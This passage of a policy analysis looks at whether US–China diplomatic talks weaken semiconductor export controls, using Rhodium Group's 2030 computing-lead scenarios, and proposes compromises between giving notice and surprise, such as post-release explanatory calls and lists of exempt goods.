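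There is a better case for leaving some boundaries vague. Nvidia was able to design the A800 and H800 to fit just inside US export limits because those limits were exact. But American companies have to comply with the limits, so they need to know what they forbid.

### Whether talks weaken controls

Before Raimondo went to Beijing in August 2023, some Republicans in Congress urged her not to open a formal working group on export controls, according to Pakistan Today. Inside Trade's *Former officials* reports that former Commerce officials expected the new information exchange to bring the United States limited benefit, but disagreed about whether the country should be starting a dialogue at all.

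Critics fear that officials will delay a control because a meeting is coming up, then offer to drop it in exchange for something else. The 2023 exchange did not have this effect, since Washington tightened its chip rules seven weeks after the first meeting. The critics have stronger evidence from 2025. That July the Financial Times reported that the administration had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China while trade talks continued. In October Washington agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year as part of a deal. In December the same newspaper reported that, to protect the truce, Washington had shelved sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of telecommunications companies.

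The record for 2026 is mixed. Trump's guess that Commerce held back on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with Beijing supports the critics. But Rhodium Group mentions reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, which would make the pause a result of corporate lobbying. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen summit. It released the remote access rule, which Rhodium Group calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term, just before the summit. A government that put diplomacy ahead of its controls would have waited.

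The effect of talks is also hard to separate from the effect of China's power to retaliate. Washington had good reason to fear another cut in rare-earth supplies whether or not it was talking to Beijing, and cancelling the meetings would not have increased the supply of magnets. But talks do tie that fear to particular dates, because officials can always find a reason not to upset the next meeting.

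What the United States loses by making a concession depends on what China can make for itself. Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese firms in 2030. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws H200 licences.

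| US lead in computing power, 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows slowly with or without strict controls, giving them up greatly reduces the American lead. But if strict controls are what makes Chinese production grow quickly, the choice is between the top left and bottom right of the table, and the American lead is about five times either way. Rhodium Group doesn't make this argument, and the truth is probably somewhere between the two cases.

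Defenders of dialogue argue that unexplained controls speed up China's efforts to replace foreign technology and provoke retaliation. CSIS links the October 2022 chip controls, which were issued without a draft, to China's licensing of gallium and germanium exports and its action against Micron the following year. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that after the November 2026 rule, Chinese AI chipmakers were turning to domestic suppliers and developing more technology themselves. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, covers a report that reaches a similar conclusion about earlier controls.

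This is good evidence that controls encourage substitution, but not that explaining the controls would discourage substitution. A Chinese chipmaker that loses its supplier needs a new one no matter how Washington explains the decision to Beijing. China's policy of self-reliance is also older than the controls, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

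Predictability could still matter for goods that remain on sale. Dexter reports that CXMT and YMTC prefer ASML's machines to Chinese ones, although the Chinese manufacturer Yuliangsheng hopes to build up to 12 lithography machines by the end of 2026. The more likely a cut-off seems, the more reason CXMT and YMTC have to buy inferior Chinese machines now and help their makers improve them. A believable promise that ASML could keep selling and servicing certain models would weaken that incentive, though Beijing might subsidise the Chinese machines anyway.

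### Compromises between notice and surprise

Explaining a rule right after its release gives the rival state the least advantage. If officials call their counterparts an hour after the rule takes effect, companies can't use the call to stockpile ahead of it. The call mainly reduces uncertainty about what the policy means, because officials can say which buyers worry them, how they will judge applications and what the rule does not cover. It can also correct a wrong guess about why the rule was issued. If American officials did see the affiliates rule as a small adjustment, they could have told Beijing so the day it came out.

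A press release is a poor substitute for a call in which officials explain a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the remote access rule describes the rule's purpose in three short paragraphs. It does not mention the computing threshold, the five countries or the exemptions, and refers readers to the rule itself. The main drawback of a fuller explanation is that officials lose some discretion, since Beijing can compare later licensing decisions with what they said. Officials may also have to avoid questions that touch on intelligence. These drawbacks seem small enough that both governments should make such calls routine.

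A government would reveal more by publishing the criteria for its export controls early and the start date late. Washington could say that it intends to restrict exports of any machine able to print features below a certain size, without saying when. This would reduce uncertainty about undisclosed policy and about how officials will apply the eventual rule. Beijing could estimate the damage in advance, but companies would have time to design machines that fall just outside the criteria and to buy machines that meet them before the controls begin.

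This compromise suits chipmaking machines better than chips. A buyer who orders a machine after reading the criteria has to wait six months to a year for delivery, and the control may take effect before then. Chips already in a warehouse can cross the border in days. For chips, Washington could require licences as soon as it publishes the criteria and approve sales only up to each buyer's usual volume until the full ban begins. In the formula above, m would then be 1 and the buyer would gain no extra months of supply. BIS would need good sales records to do this, and companies would try to get around the limit by buying through affiliates.

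Transitional terms can also be narrow. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day exemption in the November 2026 rule for shipments already on their way. The exemption does not cover new orders.

Of these compromises, only a promise to leave some areas alone helps when policy is undecided, because it limits what the government can decide rather than describing a decision. It should also discourage stockpiling, since buyers have little reason to hoard goods they expect to be able to buy next year. But the government gives up an option it might want in a future crisis, and the rival may move sensitive work into the protected area. A negotiator would also have difficulty binding Congress to such a promise.

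The Biden administration offered something like this when it described its policy as a "small yard" of technologies behind a "high fence". It never published a list of what lay outside the yard, and by October 2023 CSIS was describing the yard as expanding, "however incrementally". A usable promise would name the exempt goods, perhaps medical scanners and older car chips on the American side and the magnets for those scanners on the Chinese side, and require several months' notice before either government removed anything from the list. Neither government gains much from restricting such goods, so both would give up little by making the promise, and it would be fairly easy to believe. But because it would cover only such goods, it would not help Beijing foresee the next rule on advanced chips.
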